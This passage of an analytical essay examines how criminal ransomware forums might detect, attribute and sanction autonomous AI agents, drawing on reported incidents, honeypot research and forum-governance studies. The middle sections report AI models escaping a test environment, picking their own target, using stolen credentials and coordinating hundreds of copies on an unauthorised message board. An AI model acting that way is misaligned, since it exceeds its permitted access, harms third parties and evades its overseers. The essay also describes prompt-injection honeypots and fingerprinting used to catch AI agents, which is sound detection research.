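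A human operator is by far the most likely explanation here, because nobody has publicly documented an ownerless agent in the criminal trade. But if such agents were common, rented servers and a purchased login would be weaker evidence of a human, since an agent would also need servers and could buy a working password from a broker. A community that treated those clues as proof of a human operator would fail to identify the agent.

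The account also comes only from Sysdig. The Decoder found no confirmation from the victim, the police or another security company, and points out that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Sysdig seems to have seen the attack mainly through commands that passed through the Langflow server, so it would have had a clearer view of the agent's commands than of the damage they caused. The server may have been a decoy, since the report mentions planted text and a captured file.

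A second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), adds a little evidence of continuity between attacks. It describes the attacker returning in July to the same Langflow server with ransomware built to target AI models and training data. Sysdig attributes both campaigns to one operator because the ransom notes gave the same email address. A copycat could have taken that address from the first report, but would then have been directing victims to another criminal. The two reports also list the same source address for the attacks, which makes a copycat less likely. The agent adapted quickly to failure in both campaigns, but Sysdig treated the shared email address as the strongest link.

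### Why other extortionists would care about a discarded key

An attack like the first JADEPUFFER campaign could anger other criminals even if no police force responded, because victims who doubt that paying works will offer less. Suppose a company would pay up to $1 million for guaranteed recovery of its files. If it thinks paying works 90% of the time, it should offer at most $900,000. If stories about discarded decryption keys lower that estimate to 50%, it should offer at most $500,000, even to a ransomware operation that would have restored every file.

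One case is unlikely to change victims' expectations that much, and an established program can point to earlier victims who recovered their files. Many such cases might change those expectations. ZeroFox judged in August 2026 that code written by autonomous agents was unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that don't work. It expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or low-reputation group rather than one of the ten leading ransomware operations.

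That would make the culprit hard for the aggrieved programs to find. CyberScoop reports that JADEPUFFER has no overlap with any established ransomware group, so the programs may have no affiliate account or negotiation log to identify it by, and no share of the ransom to withhold.

The fault is also easy to correct. The ransomware in the second campaign protected its encryption keys in the usual way, so whoever held the matching private key could restore the files. Sysdig's first report had pointed out the mistake, though it is unclear whether the operator learned of it there. Other extortionists would have had a good reason to object to JADEPUFFER because of the fault for a few weeks at most. After that, their complaint would have been about competition or the risk of a crackdown.

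### Tests for software at the keyboard

Sysdig inferred after the event that a model was involved, whereas Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, has tried to catch AI attackers as they arrive. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a network of honeypots, decoy servers left vulnerable on purpose so that researchers can watch who breaks in. The text on each server contains hidden instructions to do something unusual, which an ordinary attack program ignores because it can't read them. The system then measures how quickly the visitor responds, on the assumption that a person takes longer than a model.

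A visitor that follows the instructions counts as a potential AI agent, and one that also responds fast enough counts as confirmed. The latest published figures, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, show that by early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed. A December 2025 copy of the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows the same counts after about 16.6 million attempts, so more than four million further attempts had apparently added no potential or confirmed agents.

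The 14 may include people. The dashboard lists them as 14 attempts from only seven internet addresses, and the 11 that failed the timing test came from four of those. Reworr and Volkov describe one visitor who followed the hidden instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. They thought this was probably a person. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, one of the two researchers acknowledges that they had not yet measured how often the method mistakes humans for agents or misses agents.

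The project could also undercount agents, because it monitors a narrow part of the internet where most visitors are looking for easy targets, and because developers increasingly train models to reject instructions hidden in what they read. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a method that depends less on tricking the agent. Decoy services ask a visitor for ordinary information, such as a written record of a change, before handing over what look like valuable credentials. The researchers then compare the writing with samples from known models.

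The two steps together identified the correct model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. A separate experiment identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from four candidates in 92% of runs. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the models' writing still revealed something about their identity.

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish between who is behind an attack and what is carrying it out, and their method addresses the second question. If the attack on the food distributor came from a popular model in a popular harness, the result would fit every criminal who used that combination. The writing test picks the closest match among the models it covers, so it could also attribute an unfamiliar model's work to a familiar one.

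A ransomware program might adapt such tests for its affiliates' control panel, but the tests would also catch human affiliates who use AI assistants. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around things that a self-supporting agent would need, such as processors and cryptocurrency wallets. But they say that distinguishing autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an "unsolved challenge".

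### Nine days to find an owner

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that tracing an attack to an agent can take a long time even when the agent's owner is a company with detailed records and good reason to cooperate. OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, inferring that it might hold solutions to the problems, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws.

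The attack ran from July 11 to 13. When Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, it had worked out that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concluded on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were the likely source. For the four days between the disclosure and that conclusion, the public knew of an AI agent that had chosen its own target and had no known owner, and an agent that really had no owner would have looked much the same.

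OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems before it connected it to Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that the company realised it was responsible only after it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they no longer worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several cases of models breaking out of their test environments, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach.

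OpenAI first attributed the attack to a combination of models, including its GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed it mainly to one internal research model. OpenAI had also said that the models were trying to get the test solutions, but METR concluded in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked.

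A criminal community would have to trace an attack without the logs or an owner willing to help, and it might identify the wrong person. In an update on July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other public services. The models passed traffic through one account and stored data in another. Anyone who traced the attack to either account would have found an owner who had no part in it.

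### When hundreds of copies act together

The Hugging Face breach also makes it harder to say what "the agent" is. In its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and its partner Redwood Research examined only July 7 to 13, at OpenAI's request, which limits their account of how the agents came to cooperate to that week.

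Suppose something similar happened on a criminal forum, and moderators traced a stolen password to an account run by one of the copies. They could treat that copy as the culprit, but several hundred others took part. They could treat all the copies on the message board as one offender, but about 500 did not join the attack, and some of those may have had little information about it. Or they could blame the model, which would implicate every unrelated copy, including those that human members use to write code.

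Forum moderators usually deal with one person behind many nicknames, whom they may recognise by habits that carry over from one account to another. Copies of an AI model, however, are many separate actors with the same habits. Two accounts that write alike and make the same mistakes could belong to one group of copies, or to two humans who use the same AI service and have never dealt with each other. Similar style is therefore weak evidence that two accounts are connected.

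What the copies share is a better guide to whether they are one party. If they draw on one wallet, use the same stolen credentials and read each other's messages, the community can reasonably treat them as it would a crew of humans who split their earnings. A copy that keeps its own money and stops communicating with the rest is closer to a separate member with a common origin. Wallets are the most useful sign because they appear in payment records, whereas a forum probably couldn't see a private message board. Even wallets may be ambiguous, since unrelated offenders who use the same launderer may have their money pass through the same addresses.

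The group of copies can also change during an attack. A copy may join after others have chosen the victim, or start up afterwards with access to everything they learned. Even if moderators establish which copy bought the login, they may struggle to identify which one decided to attack the food distributor. No single copy may have made that decision if it emerged from thousands of messages written by hundreds of copies.

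### Blaming the wrong party

A community could fail to notice an agent, but it could also blame one for something a person did. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, saw signs of this mistake in the coverage of JADEPUFFER. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes his concern that reports had applied Sysdig's name for the operator to the AI and lost sight of the human. Walton thought the operator looked unskilled because they had let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key.

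A human affiliate would have good reason to encourage this mistake. After an attack on a hospital, an affiliate could claim that an agent had exceeded its instructions, or that it had been acting alone all along and had used the affiliate's account. The claim might be true, since the Hugging Face breach shows that models can attack targets nobody gave them. The records that would settle the question are probably on the affiliate's own servers, where the affiliate can delete or edit them. A forum could avoid the argument by holding account owners responsible for anything their software does, but it would still have to decide whether the account had an owner.

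Code that explains itself would not prove that an autonomous agent carried out the attack, since human affiliates use AI too. Fast corrections are better evidence, but they show only that software was handling that step at that moment, and a person could have chosen the hospital as the target an hour earlier.

A community under pressure may not try very hard to find out who caused a crackdown. When arrests begin, members want someone to blame, and those who profited from the real culprit will want to blame someone else. An account already suspected of being a machine is a convenient scapegoat because it may have no old friends to defend it, and nobody loses a human business partner if it is removed. An affiliate program could blame "the AI" for an attack by one of its best affiliates, close a minor account and keep the affiliate. Members could also scapegoat a human newcomer who writes with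 an AI's help and has few established contacts.

Moderators could reduce these errors by asking for a purchase record, a payment or a login that links the accused account to the attack. Suspicion that an AI agent runs the account should count for little by itself, since an agent can be on the forum and have had nothing to do with the hospital. But the programs and brokers that hold such records have their own money at stake, and a broker who sold the same login to two buyers might name the one less likely to complain.

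## Agreeing on a red line and paying to enforce it

Even if a purchase record ties an ownerless agent to the attack on the food distributor, someone still has to give up the agent's business to exclude it. The ransomware program would lose its share of the agent's ransoms, the access broker would lose a customer, and the forum would lose a member who may be paying fees. Whether any of them accepts that loss depends on who can make a rule and how much they expect the next crackdown to hurt them.

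### Where red lines come from

Forum owners announce their rules. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors criminal forums, describes administrators who ban members for swindling, for looking like researchers or scraping bots, and even for criticising the staff. Banned members have little chance of appeal. On Russian-language forums, ordinary members also remind each other of the rules. When someone recommended bots that targeted people in Russia and neighbouring countries, another member objected, "don't work on your own people!"

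Ransomware programs set rules for their affiliates, sometimes in writing. RansomLook's *killsec3 — RaaS Rules* reproduces the rules of a program called KillSec. KillSec forbade affiliates to encrypt the files of power stations, pipelines or refineries but let them steal data from the same companies. It put 14 former Soviet states off limits altogether, and affiliates who were unsure about a target could ask a help desk. Allowing theft but not encryption makes sense as a way to avoid a crackdown, because a power station can keep running after someone copies its files. Spanish and German authorities have still since dismantled the program and arrested three people, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

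Checking that affiliates obey the rules takes more work than writing them. Sophos' *LockBit in action* explains that LockBit also barred its affiliates from encrypting certain organisations, including those that provide acute medical care, but its operators paid little attention to whom the affiliates attacked. This light oversight allowed the program to take on dozens of affiliates. In December 2022, one of them attacked a children's hospital in Toronto. LockBit's operators apologised, issued a free decryption tool and claimed to have expelled the attacker. Several months later, they seemed unaware of another high-profile attack by an affiliate.

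Governments that shelter offenders set limits too. In the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, the implicit bargain is that victims must be in the West, according to Daily Security Review's *Nova Ransomware Apologizes for CIS Rule Violation, Bans Affiliate*. In June 2026 an affiliate of the Nova ransomware program broke it by infecting Eriell Group, an oilfield services company based in Uzbekistan. Apostol reports in *RAlord Affiliate Banned for Breaking CIS Ransomware Rule, Infecting Eriell Group* that Nova apologised, offered free help with recovery, promised not to leak the stolen data and reportedly banned the affiliate.

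A private warning from a state protector would leave little public trace, so outsiders mostly have to infer what the state will tolerate from whom it arrests. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* does this for Russia between May 2024 and September 2025, looking at which criminal services the authorities pursued and which they shielded. It calls the arrangement "controlled impunity". A particular group can therefore lose its protection while others keep theirs.

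### The debate of 2017 and the bans of 2021

Members of Russian-language forums argued about ransomware for years before the leading forums banned advertisements for it. Kremez and Farral (2017), in *How Ransomware Has Become an 'Ethical' Dilemma in the Eastern European Underground*, report that before 2016 administrators discouraged ransomware as a waste of good hacking tools and as "intellectual death". In February 2016, Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center, a small hospital, paid attackers the 40 bitcoin they demanded, then worth about $17,000. Most of the forum members who discussed the attack condemned it. A prominent ransomware operator replied that the attackers had done everything properly because they had been paid.

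The argument resumed in May 2017, after the WannaCry ransomware worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service. One member proposed banning ransomware, largely for commercial reasons. The member argued that it drew attention to malware, prompted companies to improve their security and made other criminals' tools less useful. The member admitted that a ban wouldn't stop the trade but thought disapproval might make it harder to enter. Of the replies, 48.5% supported the proposal. Some other members thought everyone should decide for themselves, as long as nobody attacked Russia.

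That figure counts replies to a post, not votes, and the members who replied may not have been typical. Kremez and Farral emphasise that administrators held the power and could exile or expose anyone who defied them. Support for a ban in almost half of the replies therefore did not guarantee one, and in early 2021 the leading Russian-language forums, XSS and Exploit, still carried advertisements for the biggest ransomware programs.

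The administrators acted in May 2021, after attackers used the DarkSide ransomware against Colonial Pipeline, which carried fuel for around 45% of the US East Coast. President Biden had also hinted at action against ransomware gangs. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* reports that XSS banned the advertisements within about a week of his remarks, Exploit did so a day later, and RaidForums followed within hours, although ReliaQuest describes the RaidForums statement as ambiguous. Exploit's staff complained that ransomware attracted "a lot of attention", according to a translated message in Dissent's *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (2021). XSS had a particular reason to worry, because DarkSide's operators had advertised for affiliates there, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads*.

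A few administrators therefore did in days what a long debate among members had failed to do. The difference was that a powerful government was now threatening to act. ReliaQuest reports that the decision divided members, that Exploit banned one who vowed revenge, and that the forum later suffered attacks meant to knock it offline, probably from people it had expelled.

The ban covered the sale and rental of ransomware and the recruitment of affiliates. Access brokers could still advertise, although ransomware attackers were among their main customers, and the ban couldn't stop members from making arrangements in private. ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban* found advertisements for "pentesting" jobs that looked like ransomware recruitment under another name. After the ban, Flashpoint, another security company, still ranked Exploit as the top source of ransomware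 advertising. Even so, XSS and Exploit still formally prohibited ransomware discussion in 2026, according to the security company Rapid7, while a new forum called T1erOne openly allowed it.

### Why a host would keep a dangerous agent

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to do what would benefit all their members. Anyone who contributes to a shared benefit receives only a small part of it, so each member prefers to leave the contributing to others. The host of a dangerous agent, meaning the program or forum that earns money from it, faces this problem when deciding whether to exclude it. The host gives up the income, while everyone the crackdown would have hit shares the benefit.

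Suppose a crackdown would cost each of 50 ransomware programs $2 million. One program hosts an ownerless agent that earns it $1 million a year and raises the annual chance of a crackdown by 10 percentage points. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent costs the 50 programs an expected 50 × $2 million × 0.10, or $10 million. The host expects to lose $0.2 million of that and earns $1 million from the agent, so it keeps the agent, even though the group as a whole expects to lose ten times what the host earns.

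Excluding the agent would cost the host $1 million, so the host would exclude it only if the host's share of the $10 million total loss were more than 10%. In a market of 50 equal programs, each would bear 2%, or $200,000, so the host would keep the agent.

Exclusion looks even worse to the host if the agent can move to a rival. If there is an 80% chance of that, excluding the agent removes only a fifth of the added risk, and the expected saving for all 50 programs falls from $10 million to $2 million. The host would now have to bear more than half of the total loss before its part of the saving exceeded $1 million. In general, it excludes the agent only if

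*s* > *E* / [*L* × *r* × (1 − *m*)]

where *s* is the host's share of the loss, *E* is what it earns from the agent, *L* is the total loss in a crackdown, *r* is the added chance of a crackdown, and *m* is the chance that the agent moves to a rival and causes the same danger there.

| Chance that the agent moves to a rival | Expected saving for all 50 programs | Share of the loss the host must bear |
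|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | More than 10% |
| 25% | $7.5 million | More than 13.3% |
| 50% | $5 million | More than 20% |
| 80% | $2 million | More than 50% |
| 90% | $1 million | No share is large enough |

The other 49 programs could pay the host to exclude the agent. If the agent had nowhere else to go, the host would need a little over $0.8 million to be better off excluding it. That is about $16,300 from each of the others, who would each avoid an expected loss of $200,000. If there were an 80% chance that the agent would move to another program, they would each have to pay about $19,600 to avoid an expected loss of $40,000. Both would be good bargains if everyone paid. But each program would do better if the other 48 paid without it, and none could sue a host that took the money and kept the agent. A rival that took the agent in could then demand payment too.

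A host also has less reason to keep the agent if it takes a smaller cut of the ransoms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of a ransom, whereas The Gentlemen offers them 90%. If the agent brings in $5 million, a host that takes 30% earns $1.5 million and would exclude the agent only if the host bore more than 15% of the total loss. With a 10% cut, the host earns $0.5 million and the threshold falls to 5%. Competition for affiliates therefore makes each one less valuable to its host, but programs that compete this hard are also more likely to take in an agent that a rival has dropped.

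### Whether any program is large enough

The model can be roughly applied to ransomware groups' shares of attacks. The cybersecurity company Nord Security counted 2,894 attacks between July and September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Two groups, The Gentlemen and Qilin, accounted for 383 and 363 of them, or 13.2% and 12.5%. If losses in a crackdown followed the same proportions, both groups would pass the 10% threshold, but not by much. They would exclude the agent only if the chance of it moving to a rival were below about 24% for The Gentlemen and 20% for Qilin.

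A program's share of victims is a poor measure of its share of the losses from a crackdown. One program may name many small victims who never pay, while another earns more from a few large ones, and a crackdown might miss either program entirely. There seem to be no public figures on how much each program lost in past crackdowns. Victim counts also include only the attacks that programs claim or researchers can attribute.

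The ransomware market has become less concentrated during 2026. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 71 active groups in the first quarter and attributed 71% of victims to the top ten. That share fell to 57.6% in the second quarter, according to *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), also from Check Point Research. Help Net Security reports that by the third quarter there were 117 brands and the top ten had 49% of victims. Totals depend on how researchers define a group. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite counted 146 active groups by June, with the five largest responsible for 43.6% of victims.

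Even together, the ten largest programs would have fallen just short of the 50% threshold that applies when the agent has an 80% chance of moving. A joint ban would lower that threshold by leaving the agent fewer places to go. But the two biggest programs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, are unlikely to cooperate, because The Gentlemen's founder quit working for Qilin after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000.

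LockBit once came closer to being large enough to act alone. Before police took it down in early 2024, it accounted for 20% to 30% of the victims named on leak sites, according to Check Point Research. A program of that size would exclude the agent even if there were a 50% to 67% chance that the agent would move elsewhere. But LockBit's operators supervised their affiliates very little, and having enough at stake doesn't help a program that can't see what its affiliates are doing.

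A newer program may not have much reason for restraint either, even if it is large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* reports that N0n, a brand researchers first saw in September 2026, claimed 133 victims in October, just six fewer than The Gentlemen. It also reports a warning from the security firm NCC Group that such brands may be experienced criminals using a new name. People who can change their name so easily may expect to be using another one by the time a crackdown comes.

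Some groups do protect something they share without a dominant member. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had looked after fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. They tended to know who belonged, watch one another's use, start with mild penalties and have at least enough recognition from the state to run their own affairs. The ransomware market lacks most of this. In the third quarter of 2026, 42 brands claimed their first known victims, and any council that programs set up to supervise one another would be an excellent target for police. The conditions are easier to meet inside a single program. The Gentlemen's leaked chats point to a core team of about nine people, who could presumably agree to drop an affiliate.

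### When one actor expects to bear the cost

So far, the model has assumed that a crackdown hurts all programs equally. The host has more to lose if police are likely to target it in particular. Suppose it would lose $20 million in a crackdown, while each of the others would still lose $2 million. Its expected loss from keeping the agent is then $2 million, twice what it earns from the agent, so it excludes the agent.

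The host would get rid of the agent even with an 80% chance that it moved to a rival, since the rival would then be the main target. The host would still face an expected loss of $0.16 million from the general crackdown, but it would avoid $1.84 million in expected losses by giving up $1 million. The other 49 programs together would gain much less. If the rival also stood to lose $20 million, their expected loss would fall only from $9.8 million to about $9.3 million. Fear of being singled out can therefore lead a host to get rid of a dangerous agent even when this does little to protect everyone else.

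This fits the 2021 bans fairly well. XSS had carried DarkSide's advertisement, so its administrators could expect investigators to take an interest. They would be safer if ransomware programs recruited elsewhere, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. They may also have wanted to look cooperative without giving up much, since they let the trade in network access continue.

A forum may also be willing to act because it usually earns much less from each member than a ransomware program earns from a productive affiliate. If a forum made $20,000 a year from the agent and faced the same $2 million loss and 10-point rise in risk, its expected loss would be $200,000. Even with an 80% chance that the agent went elsewhere, excluding it would avoid $40,000 of that loss, twice what the forum earned from the agent. A ban by a major forum could also affect many programs at once because forums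 remain the main marketplaces for access to victims' networks, according to Rapid7. But there are several forums, and an administrator has no direct control over private deals.

Large ransomware programs also have reason to fear police attention. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market*, Lotem Finkelstein of Check Point argues that police struggled to focus on one group when the market was fragmented, and predicts that Qilin's growth will make it a target. If he is right, a program has more reason to drop a reckless agent as it grows, and the market's fragmentation later in 2026 weakened that reason for all programs.

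Two ransomware programs, The Gentlemen and LockBit, may already be avoiding the United States, the country they fear most. Check Point Research found that American organisations made up about half of all victims in early 2026 but only 13.3% of The Gentlemen's and 21.2% of LockBit's, and that LockBit's share had previously been over 50%. Check Point thinks The Gentlemen's low share is probably mainly due to its stock of already compromised devices in places such as Thailand and Brazil. It finds deliberate avoidance more plausible for LockBit but can't rule out that LockBit had simply attracted affiliates from other places. If either program is avoiding the United States on purpose, it is protecting itself without any agreement with its competitors.

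A state that protects criminal groups can target the consequences even more precisely by withdrawing protection from one group. Nova gave up a ransom and reportedly an affiliate after the attack in Uzbekistan, presumably because its operators thought the alternative would be worse for them. The state doesn't have to know whether the attacker was a machine, because it can threaten the people who run the affiliate program and leave them to deal with their affiliate.

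But a protector cares mainly about its own interests. A Russian official might ignore an agent's attack on an American hospital until it became a diplomatic problem, and by then the crackdown might already have begun. Criminals also need to live in the same country or group of countries to share a protector. NCC Group couldn't conclusively link any of the newer brands it studied to a specific country, so a warning from Moscow might not reach whoever took the agent in.

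### Who would object to a ban on AI agents

A forum that banned AI agents would also upset members who make money from them. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, mentions of AI agents and two related technologies rose by 67% over that period, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Bitsight thinks takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall.

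A seller on a restricted forum advertised MONST3R-AI, a tool that independently searches computer systems for weaknesses. The buyer gives it a list of targets, a spending limit and stolen keys to commercial AI services. The owners of the stolen keys pay for the computing. The seller claimed 1,072 findings across 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify. A business like this benefits the tool's seller, its buyers and whoever sells the stolen keys. Resellers of cheap access to AI models have a similar interest, and one charged less than a twentieth of the official price for a Chinese model.

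All of them could object to a general ban. A ban on ownerless agents alone should worry them less, because someone who buys MONST3R-AI chooses its targets and budget and is plainly its operator. They might still oppose it, because moderators who can't reliably tell an ownerless agent from one with an operator could close their customers' accounts.

This group's power is hard to judge because Bitsight counted mentions, and a widely discussed tool may have few buyers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) found that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking systems as expected and mostly used AI to speed up routine work. This suggests that few members currently depend on autonomous agents but that many would resist a broad rule against AI. Bitsight also found that elite circles used "vibe coding" as an insult for people who relied on AI without understanding the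 code. A ban would therefore have supporters too, though they might well use AI themselves for work they understand.

Members could also get around a ban by renaming what they advertise. After 2021, ransomware recruiters advertised for penetration testers. The seller of MONST3R-AI already calls it a penetration-testing platform, so a rule against advertising "AI agents" might not require the seller to change that advertisement.

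Agents would become harder to exclude as they became more useful. Suppose the agent in the example learned to earn its host $3 million a year without becoming any more dangerous. The host would then give up the agent only if the host bore more than 30% of the total loss, and no current program has that share of victims. Communities could most easily ban ownerless agents before any of them had become a leading affiliate, but there would also be little evidence then that a ban was necessary.

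### A rule about targets or a rule about agents

A rule against certain targets avoids much of this opposition and doesn't require anyone to decide who is human. If affiliates may not attack hospitals, moderators only need to establish which account attacked one. In the earlier illustration of tracing an attack, they could enforce this rule because they were 90% sure they had the right account, even though they were only 36% sure that it belonged to an ownerless agent that had chosen the target itself.

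They would also need the rule mentioned earlier, that account holders answer for whatever their software does. ReliaQuest describes a forum with a similar rule, which holds members responsible for everything posted from their accounts, even if someone has hacked those accounts. Such a rule would occasionally be unfair, but administrators who ban people for criticising them may accept that.

A target rule would also cost the host less. Suppose $100,000 of the $1 million that the agent earns its host comes from hospitals and similar victims, and attacks on them cause almost all of the added risk. A host would benefit from stopping only those attacks if it bore just over 1% of the total loss. Each of the 50 equal programs bears 2%, so each would enforce the rule unless the agent had at least a 50% chance of carrying out the same attacks through a rival. Programs that would not give up the agent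 might therefore still restrict what it attacked.

Enforcing a red line works only if the host can see what the agent attacks and the agent changes its behaviour in response. The host might refuse to provide encryption software until its staff had approved the victim, but that would slow down its human affiliates and would not stop an agent that only stole data. An agent could also attack many forbidden targets overnight, before the host's staff had looked at the first.

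A ban on agents would be better at preventing the first attack than a target rule, which lets an agent keep its account until it has hit something forbidden. A single attack may be enough to bring on a crackdown. If ownerless agents were much more reckless than human affiliates, a community might reasonably prefer to exclude them in advance, even though it would wrongly accuse some humans. Nobody can estimate how reckless such agents would be, because there is no record of them.

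Lists of forbidden targets can also miss companies that essential services depend on. KillSec's rules covered power stations and pipelines, and LockBit's covered acute medical care, but an affiliate could read both without learning that a regional food distributor supplied several hospitals. Help Net Security reports that Check Point attributes most choices of victim to easy access and opportunity, so an affiliate with a working login may never find out who the company's customers are. An agent could probably research those customers faster than a human affiliate could, but it would have little reason to unless the program penalised it for the foreseeable effects of its attacks.

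## Punishing or pressuring an actor with no person behind it

To enforce a red line, the operators of a ransomware program need a penalty that the offender would rather avoid. Criminal communities have several, from a bad review to a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's door. They developed these penalties for people, who can lose money, reputation, freedom or health, whereas an ownerless agent can lose only some of these.

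### What each penalty takes away

The table lists the main penalties and what each one acts on. The last column is inference.

| Penalty | What it acts on | Does an ownerless agent have this to lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | Income, reputation | Yes, while it sells under a lasting name |
| Scammer label | Income, reputation | Yes, until it changes its name |
| Loss of deposit | Money | Yes, up to the size of the deposit |
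| Withheld ransom share | Income | Yes, if the program collects the ransom first |
| Ban | Income, reputation | Yes, but not much if it can return cheaply |
| Attack on its servers | Income | Yes, while the servers are down |
| Publication of real identity | Liberty | No, though a front person does |
| Threats of violence | Body | No, though a front person does |
| Withdrawal of state protection | Liberty | No, though its human partners do |

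Lusthaus describes some of the harsher methods. Offenders flood each other's systems with traffic to knock them offline. They also publish personal details (doxing), which can lead to an arrest, and make false emergency calls (swatting). Anyone who lacks the skill can hire somebody to do it.

Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, point out that drug gangs and mafias use the threat of violence to settle disputes, even if they seldom carry it out. Criminals who meet only online mostly lack that threat. Groups whose members know each other offline do have it, and an ownerless agent would stand out most in those groups because it would be the only party nobody could hurt.

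Doxing has a partial equivalent for an agent. The Daily Swig, a cybersecurity news site, mentions a case in which someone published a scammer's address, phone number and information about their relatives. An agent has none of these, but it has servers and wallets. If someone published their details, hosting companies, police and rival criminals could use them to shut the agent down or rob it, though the exposure wouldn't embarrass it.

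Bad reviews would affect an agent much as they affect a person, because they work by sending customers elsewhere. In May 2026 a seller called "angola" used the Exploit forum to advertise a custom AI for finding and exploiting software flaws. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) judged it unlikely that the tool would appear there again, because customers had complained on the forum about AI malware. Buyers may have driven out the product without help from moderators, but the evidence is thin, since the complaints may have been about other AI products and ZeroFox was predicting what the seller would do. It reports no formal penalty.

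Customers also complain about different things from those that provoke a crackdown. Someone who buys a working login from an agent that attacked a hospital the week before has no reason to leave it a bad review.

### How often the penalties work on people

The most detailed evidence comes from Darkode, an English-language marketplace that vetted its few hundred members, who included some of the best-known cybercriminals of its day. A hacker leaked its files in 2013, and police closed it two years later. Dupont and Lusthaus studied 160 disputes from the section where members reported each other. Twenty ended in a ban (12.5%), two in a suspension (1.2%) and 15 in repayment (9.4%). The other 123 (76.9%) ended in none of these, although administrators took part in almost 80% of the disputes. In about half of the disputes they joined, administrators gave an opinion and left the members to settle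 it themselves.

These figures probably understate how often offenders faced some consequence. Administrators sometimes locked a seller's thread or added a member to a list of people with a bad reputation. The leak didn't include private messages, so the researchers couldn't see any settlements reached there. Some of the accused were presumably innocent. Lusthaus also notes that ordinary courts leave many complaints unresolved.

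Most of the Darkode disputes were small and commercial. The median loss was $300 and the largest was $18,000. Sellers had taken the money and delivered nothing, or delivered something that didn't work. None of the researchers' categories covers a member who attracted the police. Someone who has lost $300 knows how much they lost and who took it, so an arbitrator can order repayment. A crackdown may harm hundreds of members, but none of them has made a deal with the culprit that an arbitrator could enforce.

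Even victims with a clear claim may not pursue it. Ivan, a former cybercriminal from Eastern Europe, told Lusthaus that he once paid a new programmer in full in advance. Ivan said he would probably have accepted the loss if the programmer had kept the money, because posting on a forum would not have helped.

A penalty also depends on whether the forum enforces its own rules, because members have little reason to fear a low reputation score if it doesn't. *Then and Now*, by Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, compares Carders.de, a German-language market that failed, with a working Russian-language market given the pseudonym HackMarket.ru. On Carders.de, banned members had higher reputation scores on average than normal members, and known swindlers received about as many approaches from potential trading partners as anybody else. Members were supposed to make five posts before entering the public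 trading area, but more than half of those who traded there had started earlier.

HackMarket.ru held something closer to trials. Members who complained had to supply evidence such as chat logs or payment records, and the accused lost automatically if they didn't reply within seven days. One hearing, over $2,800, lasted 29 days and ended in a ban. In another, the seller escaped punishment by showing that an internet fault had stopped him from acknowledging a payment. People came to defend themselves when they could have registered again, which Allodi and colleagues take as evidence that they valued their accounts. Getting back in was slow because administrators checked newcomers' profiles on other forums.

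An ownerless agent might defend itself well in these trials, because it could answer any complaint within seconds and produce a full set of chat logs, genuine or forged. According to The Daily Swig, some forums ask trusted members to examine the evidence because parties may fabricate it.

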